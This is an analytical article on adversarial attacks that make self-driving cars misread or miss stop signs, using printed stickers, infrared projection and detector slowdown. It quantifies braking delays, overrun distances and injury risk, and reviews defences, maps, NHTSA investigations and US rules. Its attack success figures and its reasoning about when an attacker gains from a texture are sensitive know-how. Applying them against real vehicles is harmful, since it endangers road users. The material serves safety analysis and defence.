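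This is an advantage over defences that need extra frames or computing time. Wu and colleagues found that their on-demand detector became less reliable at high speed, partly because the car saw the sign in too few frames to track it before the defence could activate. Waiting to confirm that the sign had disappeared also used up braking distance.

LAMDA's gains against printed patterns were modest. On RP2 patterns, it raised accuracy by 1.9 to 7.9 percentage points across four classifiers and two sets of signs, and the best classifier still misread about 31% of the altered signs. Its main strength was that it improved every classifier against every attack, whereas each of the nine other defences that the team tested made at least one classifier worse against at least one attack.

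The team also attached two printed bars to a real 35 mph sign, covering about 19% of it, and photographed it from four distances between 0.76 m and 4.58 m. The four ordinary classifiers classified it correctly in 6 of 16 cases, and the LAMDA versions in 12 of 16. The 16 cases come from only four photographs, all taken too close for a car at normal speed to react.

MohajerAnsari and colleagues designed the adversarial patterns on other models, so the tests measure resistance to transferred attacks. They don't show how LAMDA performs against an attacker who optimises a pattern directly against it. This is a serious gap because an attacker who knows about a defence can often design around it. The classifiers also received cropped signs, so the results don't show whether a car would find the sign earlier.

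### Turning a stop sign into a speed limit

The strongest recent results for getting a stop sign misread as a speed limit sign come from infrared light instead of printed stickers. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, the attacker shines an infrared lamp through a patterned transparent film onto the sign. This projects a pattern that is invisible to people but recorded by cameras without an infrared filter.

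In digital tests, at most 76.4% of altered German stop signs were classified as the intended speed limit. Changing higher speed limits to the lowest one succeeded 96.1% of the time, and changing lower limits to the highest succeeded 99.9% of the time. The best rate for American stop signs was 98.5%. The team attributes the better American results to a smaller data set with fewer types of sign.

Bright light weakened the attack. In one of the brightest simulated settings, only about 15% of the German stop signs were misclassified as speed-limit signs. The physical tests were done with about 1,000 lux on the sign's surface, while Ma and colleagues measured about 7,000 lux on a cloudy day and 18,000 in sunshine. The attack is therefore more plausible at dusk or in deep shade than on an open road at midday.

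The team also drove past a stop sign, starting 30 m away, with the camera mounted at the rear-view mirror. The classifier classified the sign as the intended speed limit in 96.3% of frames at 10 km/h and 84.5% at 30 km/h. The team counted cropped frames and did not connect the classifier to a brake or throttle.

*The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) used an infrared display in front of a real stop sign. The most common wrong label was "Speed Limit 30" or "No Vehicles", depending on the distance.

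## What a braking delay means for road safety

A car can recognise a stop sign late and still stop in time. Its spare time is the longest delay it can afford:

spare time = (distance at which the car recognises the sign − minimum braking distance) / speed

A braking delay causes a violation only when it is longer than the time the car can lose and still stop at the sign. In the Town07 test by Romano Martinez and colleagues, a car travelling at 85 km/h had only 0.18 seconds to spare at the ordinary sign. The altered sign delayed braking by about 0.62 seconds, 0.44 seconds more than the car could lose, so it passed the sign before stopping.

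### The same lost distance at 35 mph

The car had to be 14.6 m closer to the altered sign than to the unaltered one before it recognized it. If a car with the same detector and brakes lost the same distance at 35 mph (15.6 m/s), the outcome would depend on how hard it braked. The study doesn't state how hard its car braked, so the table uses the two decelerations assumed earlier.

| Assumed deceleration | Braking begins, altered sign | Distance needed from 35 mph | Car stops | Spare time left |
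|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 36 m before the sign | 20 m | 16 m before the sign | 1.0 s |
| 8.7 m/s² | 22 m before the sign | 14 m | 8 m before the sign | 0.5 s |

The car stops in time in both cases. At 35 mph, it covers 14.6 m in 0.93 seconds, and with an ordinary sign it would have had 1.9 or 1.4 seconds to spare. The calculation assumes the detector recognises the sign at the same distance at both speeds. This probably slightly understates how far away the slower car would recognise the sign, because its camera takes more frames per metre.

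By the same figures, the car could still have stopped at the altered sign from speeds up to about 75 km/h (47 mph) at the gentler deceleration and 70 km/h (43 mph) at the harder one. The Town07 overrun therefore applies to fast roads. On a 35 mph street, a texture would have to shorten the recognition distance by well over 20 m to cause an overrun.

### Overrun and speed at the line

The table below is for a car that can recognise an ordinary stop sign 40 m before the line, roughly where YOLO v5 began to detect one in the roadside footage, and that brakes at 6 m/s². The delay covers everything that postpones braking, including the frames a tracker needs to confirm the sign. Each cell gives how far the car overruns the line and its speed as it crosses.

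| Speed | Spare time | 0.5 s delay | 1 s delay | 1.5 s delay | 2 s delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 2.6 s | stops | stops | stops | stops |
| 30 mph | 1.9 s | stops | stops | stops | 2 m, 10 mph |
| 35 mph | 1.3 s | stops | stops | 4 m, 15 mph | 12 m, 26 mph |
| 40 mph | 0.7 s | stops | 5 m, 16 mph | 13 m, 28 mph | 22 m, 37 mph |
| 45 mph | 0.3 s | 4 m, 15 mph | 14 m, 29 mph | 24 m, 38 mph | 34 m, 45 mph |

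Going from 25 to 45 mph cuts the spare time by almost nine-tenths, because the faster car needs more of the 40 m for braking and covers the rest faster. At 50 mph it would overrun the line even if it braked without delay.

A car that brakes only slightly late can still cross the stop line fairly fast. In this example, a car that overruns the line by 1 m crosses it at about 8 mph. Under steady braking, a car loses most of its speed near the end of its stopping distance, and a car that brakes late covers that stretch beyond the line.

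Other attacks can cause much longer delays. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Impact Analysis of Inference Time Attack of Perception Sensors on Autonomous Vehicles*, slowed a detector in a CARLA-based simulation from about 0.1 seconds per image to 3 seconds. With a three-second delay, even the 25 mph car in the table would overrun the line by about 4 m. The detector outputs its results one item at a time, and the attack slows it by making that list very long. A texture that only lowers a stop sign's score would not slow the detector in this way.

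A larger sign is a crude remedy, but it would add spare time without any change to the car. If recognition depends on the sign's height in pixels, replacing a 30-inch sign with a 36-inch one extends the recognition range from 40 to 48 m. At 45 mph, that increases the spare time from 0.3 to 0.7 seconds.

### From speed to injury

The tests of altered stop signs recorded where the car stopped, not whether it hit anyone. Any estimate of harm therefore has to start from speed. A car's kinetic energy, which a crash has to absorb, grows with the square of its speed. If the car has begun to brake before the line, the share of its original energy that remains there is

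energy left at the line = overrun / minimum braking distance

The 35 mph car crosses the stop line with 19% of its initial kinetic energy if braking is delayed by 1.5 seconds, and with 57% if it is delayed by 2 seconds. The extra half second therefore triples the energy that could injure somebody at the line.

The speed at impact also depends on where the other person is. The car would reach a pedestrian on a crossing just beyond the line at nearly the speed in the table, but it would have braked more before reaching a vehicle in the far lane. On the assumptions used earlier, the Town07 car passed the altered sign at 40 to 48 km/h and would have slowed to between 29 and 35 km/h after another 5 m.

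The late-braking car then came to rest 10.3 m past the sign, which at many junctions would be in the path of crossing traffic. Drivers on the other road may have no stop sign and no reason to slow down. In that case, their speed could determine how bad the crash is, and the late-braking car's low speed would do little to protect its occupants.

A violation doesn't always lead to a crash. The junction may be empty, or the car may detect crossing traffic and brake for it. A short overrun on a quiet street matters mostly because the same software might also brake late on a faster road.

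### Who depends on the car seeing the sign

Altered stop signs pose the least risk to drivers whose cars only warn them. An older Tesla manual for the Model S describes a Stop Light and Stop Sign Warning that never applies the brakes and may miss signs absent from the car's map. If a texture suppressed such a warning, the driver would still see the sign and control the brakes. The danger is that a distracted driver may have come to rely on the warning.

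Supervised systems that brake for signs create a harder problem. Tesla tells drivers that its Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control shows a red stop line on the touchscreen when the car is going to stop, and that without this line the car will not slow down. The driver therefore has to notice the missing line early enough to brake.

Suppose the car normally brakes at a gentle 3.4 m/s². At 35 mph, it would start braking 36 m before the stop line. If it doesn't, and the driver notices and brakes at 6 m/s² one second later, the car will stop almost exactly at the line. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds, the car will cross the line at about 22 mph. A supervising driver can therefore make up for a missed sign, but only by reacting quickly or by not waiting to see whether the car will brake.

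American regulators still place the responsibility on the driver. *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), the notice that opened NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's system, describes the driver as "fully responsible at all times". But NHTSA is also examining whether the software's unexpected actions leave a driver enough time to step in.

A car may have cues other than the stop sign. Tesla's stopping function also responds to painted stop lines, which a texture on the sign does not change. Where its road ends at a T-junction, the car can stop because its map shows the junction. An altered sign is therefore probably most dangerous at an unmapped crossroads with worn or missing road markings.

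Driverless cars have no supervisor to correct a late stop. On September 3, 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin with its Cybercab, which has no permanently attached brake pedal or steering wheel, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). In an earlier investigation of the supervised version of Full Self-Driving, NHTSA said the system relied only on cameras to detect and respond to the road ahead. If the Cybercab's software works similarly, its passengers depend more on camera recognition than anyone else discussed here, except where a map marks the stop.

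### Maps as a safeguard

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, says it instead maps an area in detail, including the stop signs, before its cars begin operating there. The cars then compare this map with live sensor data to work out where they are, so they don't depend on GPS alone.

Putting a sticker on a stop sign does not change the car's map. If the map contains the stop and the car knows its position, the software can plan to brake long before a camera could make out the sign. The planner's look-ahead distance then replaces the recognition distance in the formula for spare time, so a texture that delays the camera by a second does not reduce the spare time. The PASS simulations support this, since ShapeShifter caused no violations once the map included the stop sign.

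Such a stop doesn't require a physical sign. Popular Science's *How Waymo is teaching self-driving cars to deal with the chaos* reports that Waymo's maps can include implied stops in parking lots where needed signs are missing.

Mapped signs can also protect a car from other vehicles' mistakes. Waymo's (2020) description of its maps gives the example of a vehicle approaching from a side road. The map shows that this vehicle has a stop sign, so the Waymo car can react if the other vehicle is travelling too fast to stop. A car's map could therefore reduce the harm when an adversarial texture prevents another car from recognising a stop sign.

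Maps help least where the road has recently changed. Waymo says its cars respond to temporary stop signs, which they must recognise on sight until someone adds the signs to the map. Tesla warns that its own function may or may not stop for them. Temporary changes can cause trouble even for a company with detailed maps. Waymo recalled its software in 2026 because, according to NHTSA, it could allow a car to enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed. An altered temporary sign at roadworks would be harder for a driverless car to handle than an altered permanent one.

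Another difficulty arises when the map contains a stop sign that the cameras don't detect. The sign may be hidden, or the city may have removed it. In its 2020 description, Waymo says that its cars compare sensor data with the map, report changes automatically and share them with the fleet, in some cases after a check by the mapping team, but it doesn't say whether a car follows the map or its cameras in the meantime. A cautious system would keep the stop until a person had confirmed that the sign was gone. If a system relied too heavily on its cameras, one altered sign could introduce an error into every car's map.

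In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), NHTSA asks Tesla to describe how its system handles conflicts between map data and perception. The answer would help considerably in judging how much a texture on a mapped sign could affect braking.

### Why not just knock the sign over?

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* compares the effort an attack takes with how well it works. Making an adversarial sign takes expertise, and the attack may not transfer to a passing car's recognition system. Knocking the sign over requires no knowledge of machine learning and works at every distance, from every angle and in any light.

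Even without an attacker, cars will encounter fallen signs and junctions that are missing a stop sign they should have, so their designers have to plan for missing signs. The paper also questions the value of a detector that resists tiny alterations but performs worse on ordinary signs. Such a detector could easily cause more deaths than it prevents, because ordinary signs are vastly more common than altered ones.

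This is sound advice for designers. A car that relies on its map to know where to stop, or slows at any junction where it can't tell who has priority, is protected if a sign has fallen or is hidden.

But for an attacker, a texture could have advantages over a fallen sign. A missing stop sign also endangers human drivers, so somebody is likely to report it. If people can still read an altered sign, they may take the pattern for graffiti and leave it there. The paper acknowledges that a less noticeable attack may be easier to deny and may go undetected for longer.

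The same pattern can also affect many cars that run the same software, because they share weaknesses in a way that human drivers don't. Failures can also recur without an attacker. In NHTSA's Tesla investigation, several of the reported incidents took place at a single junction in Joppa, Maryland, where cars using Full Self-Driving had trouble with a red light. NHTSA considered the problem possibly repeatable and understands that Tesla has since dealt with it at that junction.

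Both advantages are smaller than they sound. The textures that worked best outdoors, such as ShapeShifter's, were conspicuous, and the stickers that hid a stop sign from one commercial car on every drive failed on another car. A fallen sign works against every camera. An attacker therefore has little reason to print a texture just to cause crashes, but has a better reason if the aim is to make a particular company's cars fail while other traffic carries on normally.

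The comparison with a fallen sign also fits attacks that hide a sign better than attacks that change its label, because a stop sign misread as a speed limit gives the car a false instruction rather than none. A planner that drives cautiously when no sign is detected may not do so when it receives a speed limit that was apparently read with confidence.

### Automated cars that broke stop rules without an attack

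When NHTSA opened the Tesla investigation in October 2025, it estimated that 2.88 million cars had the system. It had identified 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, with 23 injuries and no deaths. By the time of its December letter, it had received 62 complaints, 14 crash reports from the manufacturer and four media reports.

Most of the incidents involved red lights or driving in the wrong lane, so the totals aren't a count of missed stop signs. In at least some of the crashes, the car appears to have stopped completely for the red light and then driven on, so these don't seem to be failures to see the signal. The totals also can't give a failure rate, because many incidents probably go unreported and the notice doesn't include the distance driven.

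On July 6, 2025, a Tesla Model 3 failed to stop at a stop sign in Buena Vista Township, New Jersey, and hit a Honda Civic that was turning left. The Civic's 82-year-old driver died, and the four people in the Tesla suffered moderate injuries. Lambert (2026), in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, matched the crash to a report in which Tesla told NHTSA that a driver-assistance system was "Verified Engaged".

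This doesn't establish that the software failed to detect the sign. The reporting rule covers any driver-assistance system in use within 30 seconds of impact, and the driver has to switch on Tesla's stop-sign function. A car with only steering and cruise control active would have driven past the sign even if the software had recognised it. The police investigation was still open in September 2026.

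Waymo's cars had a problem with school buses, which extend a stop arm and flash red lights while children get on or off. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traces the fault to an August 2025 software release that changed how its cars predicted what others would do. A car would slow or stop for the bus, then drive on to get out of the way when its software determined that it might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. In the first known case, the car slowed to 5 mph before proceeding. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

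In these cases, the car responded to the bus and then made a bad decision. Better recognition would not have helped, and neither would a map, since a school bus can stop anywhere. Waymo also pointed out that the systems for avoiding pedestrians and collisions kept working while its cars passed the buses. Those systems would presumably also keep working in a Waymo that missed a stop sign, which is another reason a violation rate overstates the crash rate.

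Waymo updated the software of all 3,067 affected vehicles between November 5 and 17, 2025, but the violations continued. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one in Austin on January 12, 2026. A Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker a query about whether the bus had active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, four of them while the Waymo was waiting. The case shows that human backup is not guaranteed to prevent a violation.

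In November 2026, NHTSA opened a further inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the software update had worked. Most of the incidents took place after Waymo had finished installing the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Schools in Austin had documented 19 violations and those in Atlanta six. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026).

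None of these investigations found that an altered sign caused a failure. Researchers made the altered signs used in the studies, and the known harm comes from ordinary faults in software, supervision and remote assistance. Those faults currently deserve more attention in road safety than printed textures do.

The absence of attacks from the records is limited evidence that none have happened, though. A report that a car "failed to stop" doesn't show what its camera detected, and an investigator may dismiss stickers on a sign as irrelevant. In its letter to Tesla, NHTSA asks for the kind of data that could reveal an attack. For each crash, it requests a timeline of what the system perceived, whether that was accurate and whether it conflicted with the map. The request lists traffic signals, lane markings, and lane-use and wrong-way signs. A similar record for stop signs would show whether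 a car had recognised one unusually late, and investigators could then examine the sign.

### What US rules require

No federal safety standard appears to require a car to recognise a stop sign, let alone an altered one. The standard for automatic emergency braking covers braking for other vehicles and pedestrians. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator, NHTSA, checks afterwards. Tesla certified the Cybercab, and NHTSA opened an audit of the process and technical data behind that certification on the day commercial service began. The audit includes Tesla's decisions that some standards don't apply to a car without conventional controls.

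Once a car is on the road, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect has to recall it, which for software can mean an over-the-air update. NHTSA can demand records and open investigations. It can fine a company that fails to answer up to $27,874 per violation per day, to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. Members of the public can also petition for an investigation. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records one petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis drive too fast in school zones, with three links to video footage as evidence.

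This system can deal with a weakness to altered signs, but probably only after someone has demonstrated it on a car in use. Crash-reporting rules don't cover a car that stops 5 m late at an empty junction, which would be the most likely early symptom. Large fleets may produce such symptoms sooner than test drives do. When NHTSA opened its school-bus investigation in October 2025, Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and the regulator judged from that mileage that similar earlier incidents were likely.

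Cybersecurity rules are poorly suited to attacks that use a printed sign, because the attacker never touches the car or its network. Waymo says it identifies and reduces threats in line with industry and government best practices. In the United States, the government's best practices are voluntary guidance. A company could follow that guidance carefully without ever measuring the distance at which its cars recognise a stop sign with stickers on it.
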